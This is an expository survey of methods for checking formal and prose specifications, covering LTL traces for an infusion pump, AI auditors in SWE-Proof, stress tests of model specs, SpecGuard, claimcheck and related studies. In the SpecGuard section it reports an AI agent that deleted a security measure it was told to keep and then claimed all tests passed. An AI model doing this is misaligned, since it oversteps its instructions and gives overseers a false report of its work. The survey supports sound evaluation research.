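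*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that produces example behaviors for a formula and can plot or animate them. Users compare the examples with what they meant and revise the formula. The researchers had backgrounds in logic and still found the tool useful for their own formulas about dangerous driving situations. They were reporting their own experience, not an experiment with other users.

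An animation has to show details that the trace leaves open. Showing a nurse pressing the button, for example, assumes the second explanation of trace B, so it would be safer to show only a pump's display panel with three lights. Endless loops are also hard to animate. A replay of trace C looks like a pump waiting for a nurse who might arrive at any moment, so it needs a clear on-screen note that she never does.

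A second, independent description is useful when the critic's explanation adds a cause to the trace. Another language model gets the trace and the variable definitions, but not the critic's explanation, and writes its own account. If one account mentions a jammed button and the other a quick nurse, the reviewer learns that the trace is compatible with both and can ask about each case separately. Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence, because two models trained on similar text may well imagine the same cause. A tool called claimcheck uses a related method, blind back-translation.

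These remedies work best when the reviewer shows the template first, asks for a judgment, and only then reveals the critic's explanation. If the judgment changes, she should find out which added detail changed it and whether any evidence supports that detail. For a long trace, a replay can come before the template, since few people will read 40 steps of identical sentences carefully.

Roy and Huang's experiments suggest how much influence to give a critic's explanations. Their program can use hints such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and they tested it with wrong ones. When the wrong hints only changed the order in which the program compared candidates, the thorough version still found the right formula every time. When they also excluded candidates, it succeeded in only 54% to 74% of runs, depending on the setting and the kind of hint. Correct hints that excluded candidates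 reduced the number of questions by at most 16%, which seems a small gain for that risk. A reviewer could likewise use the critic's explanations to decide which traces to examine first, but keep the traces it labels harmless on her list.

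## What prose objections can say that counterexamples cannot

A critic that could only submit traces could never raise the objection "Nothing limits the dose rate", because the pump formula has no variable for the rate. Other prose objections are much closer to something a program could check, and some are further away. Here are four that a critic might raise about the pump:

| Objection | What is missing |
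|---|---|
| "A pump could run straight through an alarm" | a trace |
| "Nothing limits the dose rate" | a variable, and then a trace |
| "On night shifts, nobody answers an alarm within ten steps" | records from the hospital |
| "The formula protects patients from overdoses at the expense of patients in pain" | a decision about whose interests come first |

The objection about running through an alarm is the easiest to convert into a counterexample. In LTL, "an alarm sounds at some point and the pump never stops" is *F alarm ∧ G ¬stopped*, where *F* means "eventually". A solver searching for a trace that satisfies both this and the pump formula will find trace B or a similar one. If the engineers' formula had required the pump to stop at every alarm, the solver would find no such trace, and the objection would be false. A reviewer who receives such an objection in words can reasonably send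 it back and ask for the trace.

In the objection about night shifts, the critic denies an environment assumption. Trace D shows what goes wrong if she is right about the nurses, but only the hospital's records can show whether she is. Critics may also object that an assumption has no basis in the requirements. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a formal specification to which a team had added the assumption that an aircraft weighs more than zero. The requirements document doesn't include this assumption, so the paper treats it as suspect. Every aircraft weighs something, but if the variable holds a sensor reading, a broken sensor could report zero, and the specification doesn't define what the system should do in that case.

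### Converting the dose-rate objection

To turn "Nothing limits the dose rate" into a counterexample, the critic and the engineers have to do the following:

1. Choose a limit. The objection doesn't give one, so the critic might propose the maximum rate on the patient's prescription.
2. Add a variable. Let *fast* be true at each step where drug enters the patient above that rate. As with *stopped*, somebody has to write down how to recognize this.
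3. Rule out impossible combinations. If *stopped* means that no drug is flowing, *stopped* and *fast* can't both be true, so they add *G ¬(stopped ∧ fast)*.
4. Write the trace. In trace E, *fast* is true at every step and everything else is false.
5. Run the checker. No alarm ever sounds in trace E, so the pump formula permits it.

The checker's verdict was certain from the start because a formula's truth can't depend on a variable it doesn't mention. Any permitted trace with a running pump therefore stays permitted if *fast* is true whenever the pump runs. The first two steps were the useful ones, because the critic had to commit to a limit and a way of measuring it.

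The engineers can now test a repair. *G ¬fast* forbids trace E, but if doctors sometimes order a short, rapid dose, it also forbids a trace the engineers want to keep. Everyone could have agreed with the original sentence without noticing that they had different limits in mind.

### Objections about interests and values

Suppose the critic tries the same thing with the objection about patients in pain. She adds a variable for pain and submits two traces. In one, a false alarm stops the pump and the patient lies in pain until a nurse comes. In the other, which a more lenient formula would permit, the pump keeps running during a real alarm and the patient gets an overdose. The checker confirms both verdicts. The engineers accept them, agree on what the variables mean, and find both kinds of event in the hospital's records.

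They can still disagree about how many hours of pain to accept in order to prevent one overdose. If someone writes down an exchange rate, a program can apply it, but they would then argue about the rate. The traces don't help much here, because for any version of the formula a critic could find a trace in which somebody suffers. A reader has to decide who should bear the risk before such a trace can count as evidence against a particular version.

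Some objections of this kind cannot be shown by any trace. Two hospitals could use the same pump formula when only one of them asked its patients before adopting it. The objection "nobody asked the patients" would then be true only at the other hospital, but the formula would permit the same traces at both. Evidence about what the formula permits therefore could not distinguish the hospitals, although other evidence, such as the minutes of a meeting, could.

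### "No trace, no objection"

A reviewer with limited time might still refuse to read any objection that comes without a trace, and there are good reasons to. An AI critic can write plausible complaints faster than anyone can evaluate them, and a solver would refute some of them immediately. The objection "the specification is incomplete" is true of nearly every specification and gives the engineers nothing to repair. With a trace, they at least know they must either forbid it or explain why the specification should allow it.

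The rule also perversely lets engineers avoid objections by removing variables, because a trace can show fewer faults in a specification with fewer variables. If they deleted *fast*, objections about the dose rate would become inadmissible, and a critic working under the rule could not object to the deletion.

Formal evidence isn't always better than informal evidence at finding a mismatch. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a requirement in English and code that might be wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote weak specifications or copied the code's mistake into them. HoarePrompt, a non-formal method, was better than these specifications at predicting whether the code met its requirement. The comparison concerns faulty code rather than faulty specifications, but it's a reason not to discard an objection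 just because it is informal.

How much reviews would lose under the rule depends on how often specifications have faults that a trace or a program can expose. The most detailed evidence comes from specifications of programs.

### The four auditors of SWE-Proof

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) took 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. For each one, AI agents wrote a formal specification of the repaired code, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. They did this separately for three verification tools: Nagini, which works on Python, and Velvet and Lean, which use their own languages. The team couldn't check this much material by hand, so they relied on mechanical tests and four AI auditors, each of which tried to break the result in a different way.

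One of the issues concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified outline. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the outline and has at least one point on each side. The auditors' jobs are easiest to see with this example:

- The strength auditor tries to write a program that a reader of the issue would call wrong but that still satisfies the specification. If the specification didn't require a point on each side, a program that returned an enormous box would do.
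- The faithfulness auditor looks for a situation where the specification and the issue disagree. Suppose the repair also needed a change to the code that rescales the axis. A specification that covered only the box would let that code do anything.
- The fidelity auditor compares the verified program with the actual change to the Python code, looking for a step at which they could behave differently.
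- The disclosure auditor tries to reconstruct the repair from the specification. This protects the benchmark, because the specification shouldn't give the answer away to an AI system that is taking the test.

Ma and colleagues argue that these properties are hard to mechanize because they concern how something formal relates to something informal. Cunha and Macedo made the same argument about validation.

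A program can still test a particular attack. When the strength auditor submits a wrong program, the system runs the verifier on it, using a frozen copy of the specification. The result decides whether the attack succeeds, regardless of the auditor's written report. If the program fails to verify, the attack has failed. If it verifies, the specification goes back for revision and the program becomes a permanent test case. Whether the program is wrong still depends on what the issue asked for.

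The other attacks also end in a test where possible. The system checks the fidelity auditor's claims against the project's code, and a separate process compares the disclosure auditor's reconstruction with the real repair. Unlike most reviewers, the team had the advantage of a known correct patch and human-written tests for every issue.

The faithfulness auditor cleared all 3,002 specifications that reached the final audit, including some for a second, harder set of issues. Ma and colleagues point out that the construction process makes such results almost inevitable, because any specification that was successfully attacked had already been sent back for revision. Specifications that haven't gone through this process are more informative.

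### What model-written specifications left out

To get such specifications, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 an issue and the project's code and asked for a specification, plus a program that satisfied it. A panel of three language models then voted on whether the specification had each of five faults. The table gives the percentage of specifications with each one:

| Fault | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | Average |
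|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out part of what the issue requires | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 42.5 |
| Forbids the intended behavior | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Lets a wrong program verify | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Excludes inputs the code should handle | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Makes a false assumption about existing code | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Ma and colleagues call the first of these a failure of faithfulness. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the functions the specification describes cover everything the issue requires, which is narrower than "agreement with intent". A wrong program that verifies shows that the specification lacks a different property, which they call completeness.

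Omission was about eleven times as common as the fault exposed when a wrong program passes verification. The team repeated the Nagini experiment four times. The panel rejected 1,002 specifications, and in 559 of them it found no fault except an omission. A reviewer who accepted only wrong programs as evidence would probably have passed most of those 559.

The gap depends partly on definitions, though. The panel judged completeness only for the functions that a specification describes. Suppose an issue requires changes to two functions and the specification describes only one. The verifier would accept a patch that gets the described function right and the other wrong. That patch is a valid counterexample, but to write it, the critic must first notice that the issue requires something of the other function. An omission inside a function is easier to expose, as the pair 'Q' and '7' did for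 the case-swapping method that Misu and colleagues discuss.

Outside tests can also reveal some of these omissions. In another part of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both a specification and a patch for the project, and the team ran the patch against tests the model had never seen. The panel rejected the specification 92.3% of the time when the patch failed those tests and 50.5% of the time when it passed. The panel saw neither the patch nor the test results, so its complaints about omissions reflected some real problems.

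The difficulty of the issues might explain part of this, since a hard issue could lead to both a bad specification and a bad patch. Ma and colleagues reply that the audit can't just be detecting success, because it also rejected over half of the specifications whose patches succeeded. That seems right, but difficulty could still be a common cause.

Tests are also incomplete. Without a specification, the model's patches passed the tests for 85.0% of the issues. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the known correct ones, and patches for only 58.2% of the issues also passed this check. The tests can also conflict with the issue. One bug report for the library scikit-learn proposed capping a list of thresholds at 1, but the developers instead put infinity at the start of the list. The test requires infinity, which the report never mentions, so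 a specification that follows the report fails the test.

### Requirements outside the vocabulary

The harder set of issues has real examples of objections that need a new variable. For 22 of its 266 tasks, none of the three verification tools could produce a specification that distinguished the repaired code from the old code. Sixteen of these tasks involved moving or renaming something. In one, the developers of the browser qutebrowser gave six commands a new prefix. The old and new code compute the same values, and the specifications describe only computed values. A critic who wrote "this doesn't require the new names" would be right, but no program could show it without a change to what the specifications describe.

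The author of a formal specification may leave out a requirement because formalizing it takes too much effort, even when the specification could express it. The team also had agents write each specification in structured English, using sentence patterns such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". One issue called for the web framework Django to clear an object's identifier from memory after deleting the object. The English version also required that this work if a project has renamed the identifier field, and that it not cause an extra database query. None of the three formal versions included either requirement. Ma and colleagues explain that a writer can mention such things in prose without extra work, but has to model anything mentioned in a formal specification.

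On the original 500 issues, giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%, though some of the gain came from learning which functions to edit. Having the model write its own specification made no difference. On the larger tasks, where a typical change touches nine functions, even a correct specification didn't help: the model solved 61.2% of them without one and between 55.8% and 59.9% with one. Ma and colleagues think the specification drew the model's attention to a small part of the work. A review built entirely around checkable counterexamples could have the same effect on a human reader.

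### How much the auditors' votes are worth

The 42.5% figure is based on votes by language models. In the Nagini runs, nearly every vote followed at least one experiment, such as running a candidate program through the verifier. But the verifier can't show that the issue required the missing function, so the panel had to interpret the issue to decide that.

The votes were fairly consistent. Any two members of the Nagini panel gave the same verdict on faithfulness 88.6% of the time. Since they accepted about half of the specifications, voting at random would have produced agreement about 50% of the time. Fleiss' κ, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

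κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These numbers give a κ of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When a stronger model audited 2,000 specifications from the experiment that also asked for patches, κ on faithfulness rose to 0.861.

All three votes in that second audit came from the same model, so they could all repeat the same mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that agreement among models from the same family doesn't show that written rules for classifying conversations are unambiguous, because those models share biases.

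The experiment's subject matter also limits what we can infer about other specifications. A bug report usually concerns a few functions, and the developers eventually write a patch that anyone can compare with the specification. A specification of how an AI assistant should behave has no correct patch to compare it with. Omissions are probably at least as common in such specifications, but this experiment didn't measure them.

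### Specifications in ordinary language

AI companies mostly specify their models' behavior in prose, and no checker exists for such documents. A program could settle whether the pump's specification permits a particular trace, but a critic can't establish even that much about a prose specification, because a reader has to interpret the text to decide whether it permits a particular response.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in these documents by making models choose between values. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising,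 without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Adding versions in which the user already leans toward one value brought the total to over 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), then scored every answer on both values. The disagreement on a request is the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

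Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore took five OpenAI models and compared their answers with OpenAI's published Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the document and judged whether an answer complied, and an answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or unclear. The team sampled 1,000 requests from each of three groups:

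| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give quite different answers to a request and every answer breaks the rules, perhaps no answer could follow all the rules. Zhang and colleagues found examples that fit this explanation, including requests for information that could be used for research or to cause harm. Providing the information conflicted with the safety rules, and refusing conflicted with the rule to assume good intentions.

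But all five models come from one company and may share a flaw, or the judges may be wrong. The result also depends on how one counts the judges' votes. On the requests that most divided the OpenAI models, all five failed in 9.7% of cases when it took a majority of judges to fail an answer, and in 49.4% when it took only one.

The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, when chance would give about 52%, so κ was only 0.42. The whole difference from 0.861 should not be credited to formal specifications, because these judges came from three companies and had no verifier to experiment with.

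Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the document, not from carelessness. In one case, a model gave a parent the science curriculum they had asked for, which left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. No judge was consistently stricter. When another user asked how a bank assesses loan risk, o3 objected to a missing disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet found no problem.

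Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models' behavior is only indirect evidence about the specification. The models may have trained on an earlier version of it, and models that all resolve a contradiction the same way won't disagree. Agreement can hide a problem, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, where every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says no topic is off limits.

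Xie and colleagues' system, VeriSpec, checks the rules in English because translating them into logic would lose distinctions such as the one between "should" and "must". A language model compares related rules and may report a conflict only if it can describe a concrete situation in which both apply, argue that no response satisfies both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. A report that meets these conditions is about as close to a counterexample as a prose specification allows.

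VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts among 405 rules in the OpenAI Model Spec, but only five held up when the researchers checked them by hand. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to some code and wants nothing but code in reply, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule prohibits changes the user didn't ask for, and under another, code meant for use should typically run, so the model breaks a rule whether or not it corrects the error. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports. The concrete situation made the objection much easier to discuss, but someone could still defend the document by pointing to the word "typically".

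Some disagreements between judges are about which of two values should take priority. A user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis so that her friends could relate to it, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal compliant, citing a rule that lets the assistant push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant, citing a rule that lets users transform their own material. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* recommends using such disagreements to find gaps in the rules instead of counting the judgments as votes. A third judge could break the tie, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the family's wishes or the gravity of the testimony should take priority.

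## Measured accuracy of reviews with and without checkable evidence

Researchers can check a judge of a formal specification against firmer evidence, such as a test case that the specification gets wrong, whereas they could compare the judges of the Model Spec only with one another.

The ideal experiment would have the same AI system review specifications with known faults twice, once submitting counterexamples and once writing prose objections. Researchers would then count the faults it found and the false alarms it raised each way. Each study below measured only part of this.

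### Specifications run on contest tests

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. One problem gives a range of whole numbers and asks for a way to split them into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair share no factor greater than 1. For the range 3 to 6, pairing 3 with 4 and 5 with 6 is correct, but pairing 4 with 5 and 3 with 6 is wrong because 3 divides both 3 and 6.

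GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. Every correct pair meets this condition, but so does the wrong answer of 3 and 6, which makes the specification too weak. A test case containing that wrong answer exposed the fault.

A Verus specification is a logical statement, not a program, so the evaluator first attempts the same two proofs as Spec-Harness, one of acceptance and one of rejection. If neither succeeds, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code with a tool called exec_spec and runs the code on the test case. Agarwal and colleagues extended exec_spec to handle sets, maps and statements about several variables at once, as long as each variable has a limited range. This settles many cases that a solver alone would leave at "unknown". But the team dropped the proofs that the compiled code matches the specification,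 because those proofs could fail even when the code was good enough for testing. The reviewer therefore has to trust the compiler.

Many of the test cases come from contestants attacking each other's programs. After a program passes the official tests, another contestant can attempt a "hack" by submitting an input designed to break it. Each hack provides test cases for the specification:

- If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too.
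- If Codeforces accepts the input, the precondition should accept it.
- For a valid input, Codeforces also decides whether the attacked program's output is right, and the postcondition should agree.

The average problem has 158 test cases that the specification should accept, which use valid inputs and correct outputs, and 76 that it should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed every test on 57.8% of the problems, but this would have been 76.6% without the cases to reject. Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of the failures. The model wrote correct Python solutions for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong.

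The team then gave GPT-5.3-Codex each of its own specifications, along with the problem and a few of the test cases, and asked it whether the specification was correct. The table covers the 527 specifications that compiled.

| Judge's verdict | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 310 | 49 |
| incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 26% of the 191 specifications that had a demonstrated fault, and rejected 8% of the 336 that passed. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was faulty.

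The 49 mistaken approvals are well established. A concrete test case shows each mistake, so only a mislabelled test or a bug in the evaluator could overturn the result. The 26 rejections are less clear because a specification can pass some 230 tests and still have a fault. If the judge noticed such a fault, its correct rejection is listed in the table as a false alarm.

The comparison also favors the tests, which can't miss a fault because they define what counts as one. A critic reviewing a new specification would have to think of the pair 3 and 6 itself, and Agarwal and colleagues note that language models struggle to find inputs that break almost-correct programs. So the 26% shows how much a judge can miss when it reads a specification and a few examples, not how much a critic would find if it had to produce counterexamples. The judge may also have been lenient because the specifications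 were its own.

### Conflicts between an issue and its tests

A set of tests is a simple formal specification, since it accepts the programs that pass and rejects the rest. If one of the tests contradicts the task description, the tests are too strong, because they reject every correct program. This is dangerous when an AI agent writes the program. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that responded to a corrupted test by deleting a security measure the task had told it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

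Their system looks for such conflicts before the agent starts. One of their examples comes from Django, where a certain date format should print years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001". The corrupted test expects "001". SpecGuard proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests. It writes a small program in Lean that computes the intended output for any year.
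2. The TestAgent, which has no access to that program, translates the tests into Lean without judging them. It records that the output should be "001".
3. The Certifier writes a connector, which says what input to the Lean program corresponds to each test. Here the input is year 1.
4. Lean computes "0001", compares it with "001" and proves that they differ.

If the two formal texts are right, no program can satisfy both. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so the reader doesn't have to trust any model for that step. The system hides the tests from the model that writes down the intent because that model might otherwise copy the corrupted requirement. When the connector can't represent a test, the answer is "inconclusive".

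Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted tests in 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects, and used the original tasks to measure false alarms. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that could explore the code and run commands, and took the majority of five verdicts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tasks: conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
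| Corrupted tasks: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Corrupted tasks: no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Original tasks: conflict | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the corrupted tasks and found one in another 5.9% by running the Lean program without completing a proof. It wrongly cleared about a fifth as many tasks as the judge did, because it gave no answer on some tasks. The judge's instructions also allowed "inconclusive", but none of its majority verdicts used it. The judge found slightly more of the conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, roughly 8 against SpecGuard's 21 on the 349 original tasks.

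How much this helps depends on what happens to the inconclusive tasks. If the developers ignore them, 43% of the conflicts reach the agent, which is slightly worse than with the judge. If a person examines every task that SpecGuard doesn't clear, she will see about 92% of the conflicts, but also about 24% of the tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At the measured rates, and assuming the judge clears everything it doesn't flag, the verdicts would be roughly as follows:

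| Verdict | Tasks with a conflict | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard: conflict | 57 | 54 |
| SpecGuard: inconclusive | 35 | 162 |
| SpecGuard: no conflict | 8 | 684 |
| Judge: conflict | 60 | 21 |
| Judge: no conflict | 40 | 879 |

When SpecGuard reported a conflict, it would be right about half the time, compared with about three quarters of the time for the judge. About 1% of the tasks SpecGuard cleared would have a conflict, compared with about 4% of those the judge cleared. SpecGuard's reports of conflict would therefore be less reliable than the judge's and its clearances more reliable, the reverse of what most people would expect from a system that produces proofs.

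SpecGuard's results varied with the model. It found over 70% of the conflicts with either Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, and raised false alarms on 3.4% of the original tasks with Opus 5 and 4.0% with Fable 5. With Kimi K3, the false alarm rate rose to 12.0%. Biyani and Dvijotham report the judge's results only for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its disadvantage might be smaller with another model. The judge cost $0.84 per task, compared with $0.26 for SpecGuard.

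### What the proof adds

Biyani and Dvijotham rank the evidence for a conflict in five levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Model judgment | A model says there is a conflict |
| Execution checked | A program that expresses the intent disagrees with a test when someone runs it |
| Property tested | Many generated inputs probe for a disagreement |
| Formally certified | A proof checker confirms that the two formal texts conflict |
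| Human verified | A person has also compared the formal texts with the originals |

They didn't test the property-testing level. They also point out that the evidence at every level is only as good as the interpretation of the task and the tests.

Most of the improvement over the judge seems to come from running code rather than from proofs. In another comparison, a model wrote the intended behavior as a Python program, and the system ran the tests against it. This method needed both the original and the corrupted tests, without being told which was which, to identify the point in dispute. It found 74.8% of the conflicts and wrongly cleared 3.2% of the tasks. Given the same two sets of tests, SpecGuard found 73.9% and wrongly cleared 4.9%. The Lean proof didn't improve detection, which makes sense because the theorem only confirms the result of a short computation.

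In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the connector, 20% in the account of the intended behavior, 8% in the translation of the tests and none in checking the proof. The usual mistake was matching a test with the wrong input or situation, which is the same kind of problem as a reader misunderstanding what *stopped* means.

A correct verdict can also come with a proof that provides almost no evidence for it. In a task from Matplotlib, saving a figure should succeed, but the corrupted test required an error. The Lean program had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "false" for that test. Lean confirmed that the test failed, but it would have done so whatever the test required.

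Someone with professional experience of Lean audited 60 certificates, 15 from each of the four models, and rated 52 as faithful, 2 as weak and 6 as spurious. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 of 15 were faithful. If the same proportion of its other certificates were faithful, about 41% of the corrupted tasks would have a faithful certificate, compared with the 51% that have any certificate, but 15 certificates are too few for a precise estimate. The audit covered only real conflicts. SpecGuard can certify a nonexistent conflict only if the formal texts misrepresent the task or the tests.

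This kind of certificate therefore differs from a trace like trace A, which the checker evaluates on the engineers' own formula. SpecGuard's proof shows that two texts written by models conflict. It doesn't show that the real tests forbid any particular output. In the Django example, a reviewer could separately establish that the real test forbids "0001" by running it on a program that prints "0001" and seeing the test fail.

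### Better judgment without a checkable object

Judges may miss faults partly because they read the requirement before the contract. A model that has just read "remove the front element of the list" is biased toward interpreting the contract that way. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid this bias. A translator model receives only the contract and describes it in English. A judge then compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the contract.

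Under the contract in one example, the result contains the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The translator translated this as "all elements except the last one". The requirement was to remove the front element, so the judge detected the mismatch.

They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts were Dafny contracts and mathematical statements in three proof languages: Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Most of the faulty pairs came from altering one side of a correct pair. About a third of all the pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as adding "and true" to a statement, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing signs of editing. The score is the average of two percentages, the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of faulty pairs that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50. With Claude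 Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees requirement and formal text | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

The blind translation improved every score by at least four points over a judge with the same list, though it produced nothing for a program to check. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the Lean statements, the share of faults caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4% with blind translation, so a reviewer who worries mainly about missed faults might prefer the direct judge there.

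The explanation about expectations has some support. When the translator could also see the requirement, the share of faults the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because the translations shifted toward the requirement. Giving the judge the formal text as well as the translation lowered the scores by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

The improvement was largest for weak judges. On Lean, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 54.7, barely better than guessing, to 82.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 by reading both texts, and with the translation it scored within a point of its result with the list alone. In these tests the judge also saw the formal text, so the fully blind version might still help Gemini a little. But there is little room for improvement above 95, and the method may matter less as judges get better.

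*Mathesis* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which Amster and colleagues mention, reports the opposite result on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. The direct judge had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) of 0.85, against 0.65 for blind translation. The faults in Amster and colleagues' test are artificial, and many are easy to spot. In 92% of the faulty Isabelle statements and 83% of the Rocq ones, the statement simply says the opposite of the right one. It is therefore unclear how much blind translation would help with the mistakes that models make on their own.

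A good translation can also lead to a counterexample. Once the judge notices that the contract removes the wrong element, a critic can submit the input [1, 2, 3] with the output [1, 2], and a program can confirm that the contract accepts this pair.

### Test cases that a model writes itself

Cunha and Macedo tested whether GPT-5 could come up with test cases that expose wrong specifications, a skill that Verus-SpecGym did not measure. They gave GPT-5 a requirement in English and the vocabulary of the formal model, but no specification, and asked for situations that a correct specification should permit or forbid. They then ran these test cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years. They used a hidden reference answer for each requirement to determine which specifications were wrong and which test cases were valid.

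When they asked for three cases of each kind for each of 43 requirements, 247 of the 258 were valid. More cases caught more of the students' mistakes:

| Cases of each kind | Wrong specifications missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 6.4% |

These averages include only requirements for which all of GPT-5's cases were valid (35 of the 43 in the last row). This makes the method look better than it would in use, because a reviewer without the reference answer couldn't leave out the requirements that GPT-5 had misread. One of these requirements was that users *can* see advertisements posted by everyone. GPT-5 took this to mean that users must see them, so its cases would have led a reviewer to reject a correct specification. In the run with three cases of each kind, 7 of the 43 requirements had at least one invalid case.

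Ten test cases caught every wrong specification for only five requirements, although a brute-force search showed that two of each kind are enough for most requirements. Cunha and Macedo point out that it would be extremely hard for a person to find such a small set without already knowing the mistakes. They didn't ask GPT-5 to judge the students' specifications directly, so the study can't show whether writing test cases catches more mistakes than reading the specifications does.

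### Faults that pass both tests and judges

Another way to measure a review is to look for faults in the specifications it has approved. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AUXSPEC* with specifications of 3,037 LeetCode programming problems. Each has a postcondition that defines a correct output, and an executable version for running test cases. All had passed their tests and a review by language models.

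The team then tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree. These attempts exposed errors in 31 of the problems, or 1.0%. In 19 of these, the error was in the version that the tests never run, so more testing wouldn't have found it.

Reading found many more errors. One author compared 300 of the problems with their descriptions and found errors in 21, or 7%. In nine cases the two versions agreed because both contained the same misunderstanding. Two authors also checked 100 specifications written by the models they had trained, all of which had passed the tests and the judges, and confirmed that 90 matched the problem. The errors were all in the part that defines which inputs are valid. The team could prove that the two versions agreed for 99.2% of the specifications accepted from these models, a figure that measures agreement between two formal texts rather than with the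 problem.

The system's developers read the specifications themselves, so an outsider might have found more errors or disputed some of those reported. But even tests and judges together seem to leave a fault in roughly one specification in ten or fifteen.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The table shows the share of faulty specifications that each kind of review accepted, rather than a single error rate averaged across all reviews.

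| Review | Where the faults came from | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, contest problems | The model's own mistakes | 26% |
| Judge, issues and tests | Corrupted tests | 40% |
| SpecGuard, issues and tests | Corrupted tests | 8%, and 35% inconclusive |
| Judge with a list, Dafny contracts | Deliberate alterations | 8% |
| Blind translation, Dafny contracts | Deliberate alterations | 5% to 6% |
| Ten GPT-5 test cases, Alloy | Students' mistakes | 6% |

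The Alloy figure is lower than the 26% for the contest judge, but this doesn't show that test cases are four times as reliable as a judge, because the studies used different models, languages and faults, and left out different cases. Comparisons within a study are more informative because both methods were tested on the same faults.

AUXSPEC's figures don't belong in the table because they give the share of *approved* specifications that were faulty, which depends on how many were faulty to begin with. In the contest experiment, 36% of all the specifications failed a test, and 14% of the specifications the judge approved were faulty. If only 5% of all the specifications had been faulty and the judge had the same error rates, about 1.4% of the specifications it approved would have been faulty.

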